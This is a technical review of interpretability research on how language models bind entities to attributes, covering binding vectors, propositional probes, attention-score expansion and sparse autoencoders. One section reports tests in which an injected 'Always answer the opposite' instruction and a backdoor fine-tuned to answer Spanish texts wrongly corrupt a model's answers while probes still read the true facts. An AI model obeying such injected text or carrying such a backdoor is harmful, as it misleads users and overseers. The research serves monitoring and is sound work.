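The score compares only the two cities that fit the text, so 0% means the model ranked the other person's city higher every time. Swapping both sets of vectors makes the partners match again and restores the original answers. Random vectors of the same length left accuracy at 97–100%, so the effect depends on the vectors' direction, not just their length. These results are strong causal evidence, which a probe can't provide.

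A binding vector might just be a token's position in the text. To check, Feng and Steinhardt altered the positional encoding so that the two people's activations appeared to have swapped positions. The model's answers hardly changed. Doing the same with the countries had a small effect, which they attributed to a general preference for attributes that come later.

Weighted sums of binding vectors, even with negative weights, often work as new binding vectors if the vectors of the two pairs are far enough apart. When the vectors are close, accuracy falls to about 50% because the model can't tell the pairs apart.

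Feng and Steinhardt found that the swap worked on most tasks in every sufficiently large LLaMA and Pythia model they tested, and that it worked better in larger models. The vectors also carry over between tasks. In texts with three people, erasing the binding vectors reduced accuracy to roughly the chance level of 33%. Putting back vectors estimated on the same task restored it to 88%. Vectors from sentences like "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively" did almost as well, at 87%, so the vectors do more than mark which words share a clause. Vectors from a task about favourite foods restored accuracy to 80%, and those from a task about coloured shapes to 71%.

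Feng and Steinhardt also found an exception. They gave Tulu-13B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model, two labelled options, such as "A: Positive", followed by a film review to classify. Copying the activations at an option's last token was enough to change which label the model paired with that option, even though the token was the same in both versions of the prompt. The model had apparently combined label and option at a single token, which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. A method that only compares markers across tokens would miss it.

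### From binding vectors to propositions

The swap test changes pairings but does not read them. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) introduces probes that read pairings by turning activations into statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). The paper uses Tulu-2-13b, a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 with 40 layers and 5,120 dimensions. Each text describes two people, and the probes cover 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations.

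The first step is to find the relevant words. A domain probe examines each token and returns either one value from its domain or nothing:

$$P(Z) = \begin{cases} \arg\max_i\, u_i \cdot Z & \text{if } \max_i u_i \cdot Z > h \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For the country domain, $u_i$ is the average activation for country $i$ minus the average over all countries, and $h$ is a threshold. The training labels apply to whole texts, so Feng and colleagues used gradients to find which tokens and layers hold each value. They found the value mostly at the last token of the word itself, in the middle layers.

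The next step is to find a binding matrix $H$ for which $b_E(k)^\top H\, b_A(k')$ is large only when $k = k'$. Feng and colleagues derived $H$ from the model's behaviour, because fitting it to labelled pairs, though simple, would cover only the kinds of binding vector that occur in the training texts. They took texts with two people and two countries and moved all the binding vectors to their midpoints, so that the model could only guess who lives where. Then they added a vector $x$ to the first person and $-x$ to the second, and $y$ to the first country and $-y$ to the second. The binding strength $F(x, y)$ is the average probability that the model then gives the right country.

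With no changes, $F(0,0) = 0.5$. If only the people change, the countries still have identical markers and the model still has to guess, so $F(x, 0)$ stays at 0.5, and so does $F(0, y)$. The strength rises only when $x$ and $y$ fit together. For small changes this means

$$F(x,y) \approx 0.5 + x^\top H y, \qquad H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(0,0)$$

so the second derivative of the binding strength is the binding matrix. Computing it took about five hours on at most four graphics processors.

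A singular value decomposition, $H = USV^\top$, then ranks directions by how much they matter for binding. Swapping two people's activations along only the top 50 of the 5,120 directions swapped their countries. This also worked in texts with three people, although $H$ came from texts with two. A subspace that Feng and colleagues found by gradient training worked for the first and second people but failed for the second and third.

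The binding similarity of two tokens is

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

with $U$ and $S$ cut down to the top 50 directions and the activations taken from layer 15. In other words, it projects both activations onto the 50 directions, scales each direction by its importance and takes the dot product. Using $U$ for names and attributes alike assumes that partners have the same binding vector at this layer. Feng and colleagues suspect that they do and that the vectors drift apart later, since the model seems to use the person's marker around layer 15 and the attribute's around layer 30.

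Take "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." Suppose that only two directions matter and that, after projection and scaling, Greg is at $(2,1)$ and Laura at $(-1,2)$. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Occupation | Scaled coordinates | Similarity to Greg | Similarity to Laura |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | $(2,0)$ | 4 | −2 |
| physicist | $(-1,1)$ | −1 | 3 |

The lookup algorithm first collects every token where the name probe returns a name. It then goes through the tokens where another domain probe returns a value and assigns each value to the name with the highest similarity. Here "nurse" goes to Greg and "physicist" to Laura. Both are occupations, so the output is WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). The algorithm can assign both jobs to the same person. If "physicist" were at $(1,1)$, its similarity would be 3 to Greg and 1 to Laura, so it would also go to Greg.

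### Scores on stories and translations

Feng and colleagues trained the probes on template sentences such as "Carol lives in Italy" and tested them on harder versions of the same facts. GPT-3.5 rewrote each set of facts as a short story, then translated the story into Spanish. Each text contains six facts. An output is an exact match if it contains all six and nothing else. The Jaccard index is the number of correct statements in the output divided by the number of distinct statements in the output and the truth combined. For comparison, Feng and colleagues asked the model questions and limited its answers to the right domain.

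| Text | Questions: exact match | Questions: Jaccard | Probes: exact match | Probes: Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates with injected instruction | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stories with injected instruction | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories with injected instruction | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
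| Spanish stories, backdoored model | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

A story with one wrong pairing has a Jaccard index of 5/7, or 0.71, so an average of 0.90 alongside 55% exact matches means that most failures involve only one or two facts. Many of these failures occur because a probe misses a word. On the stories, the four domain probes found the complete set of names, foods, countries and occupations in 99%, 85%, 92% and 88% of texts. If their errors are independent, all four succeed in 68% of texts, and the binding step accounts for the smaller drop from 68% to 55%. The Spanish results look similar, with a drop from 35% to 26% at the binding step.

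The binding step is still essential. When Feng and colleagues replaced the 50 directions with random ones, the Jaccard index on templates fell from 0.99 to 0.33. Giving all six attributes to one person would also score 0.33, because three of the six predicted statements would be right and the predicted and correct sets would together contain nine different statements.

### When the model's answers are wrong

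When the model answers honestly, asking it is simpler and more accurate than using a probe. The probe is useful in cases like those in the lower rows of the table, where the model doesn't. The injected instruction, "Always answer the opposite", was placed before the text and ruined the model's answers but barely affected the probes. For the backdoor, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. The model then got every fact wrong. The probes still had a Jaccard index of 0.68, but their exact matches fell from 26% to 9%.

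These two tests are fairly easy for the probes. A model that answers the opposite has to work out the true answer first, so the correct pairing should still be in its activations. The backdoor training also targeted how the model answers questions, not how it reads the text. The results fit Ravulapalli and Chadha's finding that the right pairing is often decodable when the answer is wrong, but the tests don't cover cases where the pairing itself is distorted.

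The gender-bias test comes closer to that. The texts state the occupation and gender of two people, sometimes against stereotype, and the probe checks whether the word for the occupation has a higher binding similarity to "male" or to "female". The probe was biased, but significantly less than the model's answers. Feng and colleagues conclude that bias enters both when the model builds the pairing and when it answers. A monitor that reads binding vectors can correct only the bias that enters when the model answers.

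### Order as a marker

The probes handled long phrases between a name and its country, as well as "the former" and "the latter" in that order. But when a text introduced Alice and Bob and then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former", only 44% of the outputs were exactly right. Random pairing would give 25%, and pairing by order (first name with first country) would give 0%. The binding subspace therefore seems to contain both the real pairing and the order of mention. Requiring each country to go to a different person raised the score to 76%.

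Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, isolated the order component. They used texts that list the contents of seven boxes and end with "Box Z contains the". In one example, coffee is in Box Z, then a stone is in Box M, then a map is in Box H. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, showed that one direction in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B sorts the boxes by order of mention. When they moved the activation at "Z" in that final phrase one step along this direction, the answer changed from coffee to stone. Two steps changed it to map. The steps were not exact, and sometimes an object came up twice or not at all. They found the same direction in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and Pythia models.

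Filler words at the start of the text shift every token's position but not the order of the boxes, and the direction tracked the order. The direction was nearly as clear in texts that mention objects and boxes without putting one in the other, such as "the bell and Box F are scattered around". The direction therefore mostly encodes rank ("first", "second" and "third"). The model apparently uses equal rank as a sign that two things belong together, which is usually right but fails on sentences like the one about Alice and Bob.

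This suits SAEs better than random markers would, because the rank "first" recurs from text to text. A single rank is not enough when each entity has several attributes. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* found its grid of entity and relation ranks in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. An attribute's output score was highest when its activation lay in the attribute's own cell, and fell smoothly as the researchers moved the activation away. Disturbing activations along the grid's directions sharply reduced accuracy, whereas disturbing them along random directions had little or no effect.

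### Three ways to retrieve a partner

Most of this evidence comes from texts with two or three pairs. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of up to 20 pairs and found that order alone no longer explains the models' answers.

Their experiment patches the activation at the last token, just before the model retrieves its answer. A small version uses these two lists:

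| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann loves ale | Joe loves jam | Pete loves pie | Tim loves tea | What does Tim love? |
| Source of the patch | Joe loves ale | Ann loves pie | Pete loves jam | Tim loves tea | What does Ann love? |

If the patched activation carries "second pair", the model will output "jam". If it carries "Ann", the output will be "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original text. If it carries a pointer to the answer itself, the output will be "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms, and they found all three.

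In lists of 20, the positional mechanism dominated at the beginning and the end. In the middle it accounted for only about 20% of answers, and many of the other answers were near misses from neighbouring pairs. The other two mechanisms took over there, and which of them mattered more depended on word order. A transformer can copy "Tim" forward to the token "tea" but can't copy "tea" back to "Tim", so it needs the pointer to answer a question like "Who loves tea?"

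Gur-Arieh and colleagues summarised the mixture in a formula for the score of pair $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The indices $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the pairs that the three mechanisms select. The positional term is a bell curve that widens in the middle of the list, while the other two are sharp spikes. On a scale where 1 means identical predictions, this formula scored about 0.95 on a Gemma model. A purely positional account scored 0.44, and giving every pair the same probability scored 0.50. The comparison with the purely positional account is a little unfair because that account allows no blur. A blurred positional term alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84.

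This blur could cause errors in propositional probes. Their binding matrix comes from texts with two people, where order distinguishes them well, but the similarity measure already had trouble separating the second and third person in a text with three. In a list of 20, it would probably confuse neighbours in the middle. The lexical mechanism could help, because it requires the token "tea" to carry some trace of Tim. An SAE may well have a latent for this trace, which would resemble its latent for Tim.

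One token can also carry information about two people. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as bravery or patience. They could read both the current character's trait and the previous character's from the full stops in the current character's description. The probes for these two "slots" used nearly uncorrelated directions ($r = 0.11$). The model used the previous character's slot to tell who came after whom and whether neighbours had conflicting traits. It did not use that slot for simple questions such as who is tall, even though the slot contained the answer. A probe that picks up both slots could therefore attribute the previous character's trait to the current one.

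Bogdan and Lindsey also tried sentences that force two pairings onto one token, such as "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Open-weight models answered questions about these sentences at near chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro could answer them. The experiments on binding vectors all used open-weight models, so the strongest models may bind in ways that nobody has yet described.

### Facts that change

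In all these texts, a fact stays true once stated. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied texts that list the contents of seven boxes and then change them, with instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2" or "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1".

CodeLlama-13B apparently doesn't keep a running record of where every object is, and collects the relevant instructions only once the question specifies a box. Tang and colleagues applied linear probes at the last token of the question, after the model had processed the whole text. Probes for the location of every object mentioned were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Probes for whether an object was in the box that the question asked about reached nearly 90%, with chance at 50%. A monitor that reads activations halfway through a story would then find the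 original facts and the later changes, but no up-to-date list. Propositional probes have no rule for combining the facts with the changes, so they might well report both the old location and the new one.

When an instruction removes an object, the model marks the object with a tag that suppresses it in every box, not just the one the instruction names. Tang and colleagues used this to predict new errors. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says "Remove the hat from Box 0", the hat should stay in Box 3, but CodeLlama-13B left it out in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag at the object's token brought the object back in 66% of CodeLlama-13B's failures.

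A probe at the box's token could also detect whether the instruction had removed the object from that particular box, but erasing this information did not bring the object back. The model therefore didn't use this more precise pairing.

### How binding vectors arise in training

Any binding vectors in a transformer must come from training, because the architecture doesn't include them. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The entities and attributes were arbitrary tokens, paired anew in each sequence. The flip rate is the share of cases where swapping the binding vectors makes the network give the other entity's attribute.

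A transformer the size of GPT-2 Small reached a flip rate of 100%. So did a plain feedforward network with no attention, so attention isn't necessary for binding vectors to form. The variety of the training data mattered more. The flip rate was 23% with a vocabulary of only five tokens, and 44% when each token appeared only as an entity or only as an attribute.

Names and cities in ordinary text are close to that last case, yet LLaMA models have strong binding vectors for them, presumably because the rest of their training data is so varied. The result is still a reason for care with specialised models, because one trained mostly on a narrow kind of record could answer correctly without any binding vectors to read.

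### What the method needs, and how SAE latents could help

Propositional probes require someone to choose the domains, list their values and write templates with known answers in advance. The probe that Feng and colleagues trained could not return "nurse" or "physicist", for example, because neither was among the 14 occupations they used. The model also has to answer simple questions about the templates reliably. As *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, the method is therefore far from an open-ended one that could find propositions nobody had anticipated.

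The domain also has to determine the relation. A country always produces LivesIn, so the probes can't distinguish living in Peru from being born there or never having been there. The grid of entity and relation ranks gives only the relation's rank, not its meaning, so it may not supply the missing information.

SAE latents could remove some of these requirements, because an SAE learns its directions without a list of domains. An analyst would read the active latents at each token instead of using the domain probes, then use the binding similarity to decide which tokens belong together. The output would be pairs of latents, such as "Alice" with "dishonesty", including pairs that nobody had thought to look for. The similarity should be computed from the original activations, since the SAE's reconstruction may have lost the markers. The analyst would still need templates to compute $H$, and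 would have to decide which latents describe entities and which describe attributes.

No published study seems to combine SAE features with binding vectors. *AlignSAE* (2025) describes an SAE for GPT-2 with a "binding loss", but this loss trains one latent to represent each relation and does not link an entity to its attribute. The context-dependent latents that Sun and colleagues found are more relevant, though nobody has compared them with binding vectors.

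Two measurements would be a cheap start for any model that has both an SAE and a binding matrix. One is how much of the marker the SAE loses:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert U^\top (x - \hat{x}) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert U^\top (x - \bar{x}) \rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average activation. A value near 0 would mean that the SAE preserves the binding subspace. A value near 1 would mean that almost everything in the subspace ends up in the reconstruction error, however good the reconstruction is overall. The other measure is how much of each latent's direction $d_i$ lies in the subspace, $\lVert U^\top d_i \rVert / \lVert d_i \rVert$. For 50 dimensions out of 5,120, a random direction would score about 0.10, so latents well above that are candidates for markers such as "first person mentioned". They would still need to be checked on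 swapped pairs, because Feng and colleagues suspect that some of their 50 directions are unrelated to binding.

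## Reading pairings from attention

When Alice and Paris are at different tokens, only attention can connect them, so the link should be visible in a head's attention scores. Expanding these scores into features can show which properties of the two tokens made them match, which comparing binding vectors does not.

### Expanding an attention score

Let $x$ be the residual vector at the position that looks for information and $y$ the vector at a position that may hold it. An SAE describes each as a bias $b$, a weighted sum of dictionary directions and an error:

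$$x = b + \sum_i z_i d_i + e_x, \qquad y = b + \sum_j w_j d_j + e_y$$

The head's score is the dot product of the query $W_Q x$ and the key $W_K y$, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. This is linear in $x$ and linear in $y$, so the two sums can be multiplied out like brackets in school algebra:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} z_i w_j\, g_{ij} + \text{bias terms} + \text{error terms}, \qquad g_{ij} = \frac{(W_Q d_i)\cdot(W_K d_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

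The number $g_{ij}$ measures how strongly feature $i$ at the first position increases the head's attention to feature $j$ at the second. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out, it depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it without running the model. This is more complicated in practice because many models normalise the vectors first, and many rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so $g_{ij}$ changes with the distance between the tokens.

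Suppose the text is "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London", followed by a question about where Alice lives. Two features are active at the end of the question, "asks for a city" with strength 1 and "asks about Alice" with strength 2. Both city tokens have "city name" with strength 3. An earlier head has also copied each person's name to their city token, so Paris has "follows Alice" and London has "follows Bob", each with strength 1.5. All the numbers are invented. The last factor in each product is $g_{ij}$.

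| Feature pair | Score at Paris | Score at London |
|---|---|---|
| asks for a city, city name | 1 × 3 × 2.0 = 6.0 | 1 × 3 × 2.0 = 6.0 |
| asks about Alice, city name | 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 | 2 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 |
| asks about Alice, follows Alice | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 0 |
| asks about Alice, follows Bob | 0 | 2 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.6 |
| Total | 9.6 | 6.0 |

If these are the only two candidates, the softmax gives Paris 97% of the attention. The largest term, 6.0, doesn't affect the choice between the cities. The right fact is selected by the pairing of "asks about Alice" with "follows Alice", which contributes 3.0. If the cities trade places, "follows Alice" is active at London, so the 3.0 is added to London's score instead, even though the passage as a whole contains the same features.

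This explains the lookup, but the pairing arose earlier, when a head at "Paris" attended to "Alice". That step has its own attention score, which also needs to be expanded. At "London", the same head has to attend more to "Bob" than to "Alice", and the obvious signal for this is that "Bob" is closer. In a model that rotates its queries and keys, this signal may come from the rotation rather than from any feature in the dictionary.

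### SAEs on attention outputs

Early work asked what attention had moved, and left aside why. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, joined into one long vector. If the attention weights are held fixed, the input to latent $i$ at position $t$ is, apart from a bias, a sum over heads $h$ and source positions $j$:

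$$\sum_h \sum_j A^h_{tj}\; u_{i,h} \cdot v^h_j$$

Here $u_{i,h}$ is the part of the latent's encoder that reads head $h$. Each term in the sum belongs to one source token, so the terms show which tokens the latent's activation came from. If a latent for Alice were active at "Paris", the terms could show that the activation came from the token "Alice", which would link the two positions.

Kissane and colleagues tested models with up to 2 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, an average of 3 to 21 latents were active per token, depending on the layer, and about 80% of the sampled latents were interpretable. For Gemma-2B the figures were 90 latents and 66%. The researchers found hundreds of latents that predicted a token that had appeared earlier in the context. For example, one became active on the second "black" in a text that had already mentioned a blackboard, and predicted "board".

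The drawback is that this method treats the attention weights as fixed. In the example, it would show that "Paris" moved from the first sentence to the answer, but not that it moved because of the match on Alice. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues also trained such SAEs in *Progress on Attention* and concluded that they don't help explain how attention patterns form. Much of circuit tracing, which follows how one feature influences another through a model, has the same gap. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still freezes the attention patterns, and notes that its results therefore leave out how features affect those patterns.

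### Tracing a score to pairs of features

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already looked at which SAE features produce an important attention score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, turned the idea into a general procedure and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. They train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. For a source feature with strength $a_s$ and direction $d_s$, and a target feature in the next layer with strength $a_t$ and direction $d_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

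$$a_s\, a_t\, \left(d_t^\top W_O^h W_V^h d_s\right) A^h_{ts}$$

This identifies the heads that carried the information. The researchers then expand the scores of those heads and sort the terms by size.

One prompt mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which the model completes with "Sue". Two kinds of match contributed to the score independently, with only weak cross terms between them. A feature for "Mary" at the end of the prompt matched a feature for "token after Mary" at "Sue", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other. "Token after Mary" plays the same role as "follows Alice" in the invented example, so real dictionaries do contain some features of this type.

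In a similar prompt about Aunt Sally, Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key side of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The feature pair was therefore a cause of the answer, at least in that prompt.

In another case, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that some heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two fitted, and others did so when they clashed. The pair banana–yellow raised the score of the first group and lowered that of the second, while banana–red did the reverse. They found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model works out the banana's colour and compares it with the colour in the question. Strengthening one "red" feature and weakening one "yellow" feature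 in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The decision depended on a product of features at two tokens, which a list of features can miss.

None of this tests the kind of binding in the Alice and Bob texts. It is general knowledge that bananas are yellow, and the aunt prompts contain only one aunt. Kamath and colleagues list entity binding as future work.

### Binding inside the query-key space

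Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test, without an SAE, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They gave Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B texts that place nine objects in nine labelled boxes, then asked which box one of the objects is in. They looked inside individual attention heads for order of mention and object identity, two of the three mechanisms that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found.

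Their method averages the table $qk^\top$, which contains every product of a query entry and a key entry, over many texts. It does this once for boxes that match the question in the chosen respect and once for boxes that don't, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[qk^\top \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

Suppose each query is $(m, 1)$ and each key is $(n, 1)$, where $m$ and $n$ are 1 or −1 and represent order, and the constant 1 represents everything else. The average table has 1 and 1 on its diagonal when $m = n$, and −1 and 1 when $m \neq n$. The off-diagonal entries average to zero in both cases, so subtracting the second table from the first leaves 2 in the top left corner and zero elsewhere. The difference contains only the order, so its singular value decomposition gives the order's directions in the queries and keys.

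In real heads, order took up 2 or 3 dimensions and the identity of the object 9 or 10, regardless of how many objects the texts contained. Lee and colleagues tested these subspaces by swapping the corresponding parts of two boxes' keys. Swapping either part moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had a negligible effect. For order, they used test questions about objects they had not used to find the subspace. This is good causal evidence about attention, but they didn't measure the effect on the model's final answer. They also tested only the nine heads that attended to the correct box at least 30% of the time.

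The subspaces also split each score into parts due to order, identity and everything else. In one example, the head relied more on identity than on order, and the order part was higher for a wrong box than for the correct one. A noticeable part of the score came from neither. An analyst could use such a split to see that a correct answer depended on a weak match, which the final attention weights don't show.

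The method requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as a match, and it works poorly when a head has too few dimensions. In a small trained head with two hidden variables, Lee and colleagues recovered the size of each variable as long as both fitted into the head. Otherwise, the head stored them in overlapping directions and the estimates failed.

### Replacing attention with sparse parts

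A different approach is to replace the attention layer with one that is easier to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, in which each feature has an encoder at the source token, a decoder at the destination token, and its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns to carry information between them. An analyst can see which tokens a feature connects, but not why, because the attention patterns still come from the original model.

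*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Lorsa, a trained replacement for attention layers that computes its own attention patterns. Each Lorsa head reads a single direction at earlier tokens and writes a single direction at the current one. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 Lorsa heads replace a layer's 32 original heads, and only 128 are active at each token. A head's output is a sum of one number per source token, so each token's contribution is easy to see. In automated ratings on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads scored about as interpretable as SAE latents, winning 6 of 24 comparisons, losing 3 and tying 15.

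Some of these heads distinguish between roles. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three Lorsa heads move information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to first numbers from 27 to 43, one to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Another three heads do the same for the second number. If these heads are as specific as their labels suggest, "62+36=" would activate a different set, and the list of active heads would show which number came first. However, the labels come from a fixed template, where position alone identifies each number.

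*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public service that traces circuits in Qwen3-1.7B with Lorsa heads and lists the feature pairs that contributed most to each head's attention. Running it on swapped pairs would be an easy way to test whether its output shows who lives where.

### What the expansion can miss

The errors are the most serious problem for binding, because the attention score multiplies them along with the reconstructions. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and the SAEs miss 10% of the squared length of each. The reconstructions then have length 0.95 and the errors 0.32. For a head that treats all directions alike, the product of the two reconstructions can reach 0.90, each product of a reconstruction and an error 0.30, and the product of the two errors 0.10. The three error terms could therefore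 add up to 0.70, even though the SAEs explain 90% of the variance. Such losses are ordinary. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) examined public top-k SAEs on small Pythia models and found that they leave 6–17% of the variance unexplained.

Error terms will usually be well below these limits, since unrelated directions largely cancel. But binding markers are related by design, so their terms may not cancel. If the dictionary in the invented example had no latents for "follows Alice" and "follows Bob", the listed feature pairs would give both cities 6.6. These pairs would account for most of the score at Paris but favor neither city, because the terms that decide between them would be in the error. Kamath and colleagues had a similar problem with a multiple-choice question. They found that a "correct answer" feature drew the model's attention to the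 right option, but error terms hid much of how that feature had formed.

A second difficulty is that the softmax compares scores across positions. Adding 5 to every score changes nothing, so a large term can be irrelevant, like the 6.0 in the example. A position may also win because something lowered the score of its rivals. Kamath and colleagues can see such negative terms but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones. For a swapped pair, taking differences helps here as it did in the replacement test. An analyst can expand

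$$\left(s_{\text{Paris}} - s_{\text{London}}\right)_{\text{original}} - \left(s_{\text{Paris}} - s_{\text{London}}\right)_{\text{swapped}}$$

instead of a single score. In the example this equals $3.6 - (-3.6) = 7.2$, and all of it comes from the pairs that involve "follows Alice" and "follows Bob".

The softmax also distorts experimental results. Suppose a text states twice that Alice lives in Paris, and both mentions have high attention scores. Removing the match at one mention shifts its attention to the other, so the answer hardly changes and each mention looks unimportant when tested alone. *GIM* (2025) finds that this effect causes both ablation and gradients to underestimate whatever contributes to important attention scores.

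Attention computations are also spread across heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each transcoder feature to one head, they typically needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. About a quarter of the Lorsa heads in the study by He and colleagues corresponded to several original heads. In the Aunt Sally experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention of the rest. They suspect that later heads compensate for the ones they change. A correct expansion of one head's score may therefore explain only a small part of the model's answer.

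The number of terms is also a problem. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses dictionaries of 16,384 latents, with about 20 active per token. Each head therefore has 268 million values of $g_{ij}$, and each pair of tokens has about 400 active feature pairs. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 token pairs, so a single head has about 200 million terms. This is why Kamath and colleagues first determine which heads matter for a given connection.

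Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid the quadratic growth by training matched features, in which query feature $i$ interacts only with key feature $i$. With one direction on each side, they could not reproduce the attention patterns well at a reasonable level of sparsity. Around a thousand features that continue repeated text did nearly all the work. The weights offer another way to match directions up, because a singular value decomposition of $W_Q^\top W_K$ pairs each query direction with one key direction:

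$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} \sum_r \sigma_r\, (u_r \cdot x)(v_r \cdot y)$$

The sum has at most as many terms as the head has dimensions, which is 64 in Pythia-160M. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) reports that, after training, only a few terms contribute much when the tokens contain the features a head responds to. The evidence comes from a toy model and from heads in Pythia-160M that identify who received something from whom. Researchers therefore have only a few directions to interpret, but they still have to find out what each one means.

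Tracing a feature such as "follows Alice" back to its origin with a standard attribution graph adds another approximation, because the graph assumes that removing a feature leaves the set of active latents unchanged. Li found that removing one feature changed this set in the next layer's top-k SAE in 74–89% of cases. Rerunning the model after the removal gives the exact effect, so it is worth doing for any feature that an explanation depends on.

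### Dictionaries for pairs of tokens

The methods above assemble a pairing from two lists. One could instead train a dictionary on vectors that already describe pairs of tokens. Language models don't have such vectors, but some models of protein structure do. Boltz-2, which predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together, has one vector for each token and another for each ordered pair of tokens. A complex with 500 tokens has 250,000 pair vectors, so training a separate dictionary for each pair is impractical.

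Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *PairSAE*, compress the pair vectors into a short summary of the role that each token plays in its pairs. The SAE receives this summary together with the token's own vector and produces a code $h_i$ for each token. It then has to rebuild both kinds of vector from the same codes. For the pair vectors, the decoder is

$$\hat{z}_{ij} = D_{\text{row}} h_i + D_{\text{col}} h_j + b$$

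Migliorini and colleagues compared the latents with standard protein annotations. At one layer, 29% of the annotated concepts had a latent that matched them with an F1 of at least 0.5, compared with 0.8% for single neurons in ESM2, another protein model. A set of 291 latents also predicted the binding strength that Boltz-2 assigns to a complex, with an $R^2$ of 0.528. The first comparison favors PairSAE because single neurons are a weak baseline and these ones come from a different model. An SAE trained on Boltz-2's token vectors alone would better show what the pair vectors add.

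The decoder is also additive, which brings back the problem of the plain sum. Whatever the codes are,

$$\hat{z}_{ij} + \hat{z}_{kl} = \hat{z}_{il} + \hat{z}_{kj}$$

Suppose one entry of the pair vector is 1 for two residues, the building blocks of a protein, that share a chemical bond, and 0 otherwise. If $i$ is bonded to $j$ and $k$ to $l$, the left side should be 2 and the right side 0. The decoder can't produce this, and its best approximation is 0.5 for each of the four pairs. One latent responds to disulfide bonds, which join two residues, with an F1 of 0.79. It marks the residues that take part in such bonds but not which ones are partners, so if six residues form three bonds, marking all six still leaves 15 possible pairings. PairSAE was meant to find interpretable features shared by both kinds of vector, and it does, but recovering partners would take a decoder with products of $h_i$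 and $h_j$.

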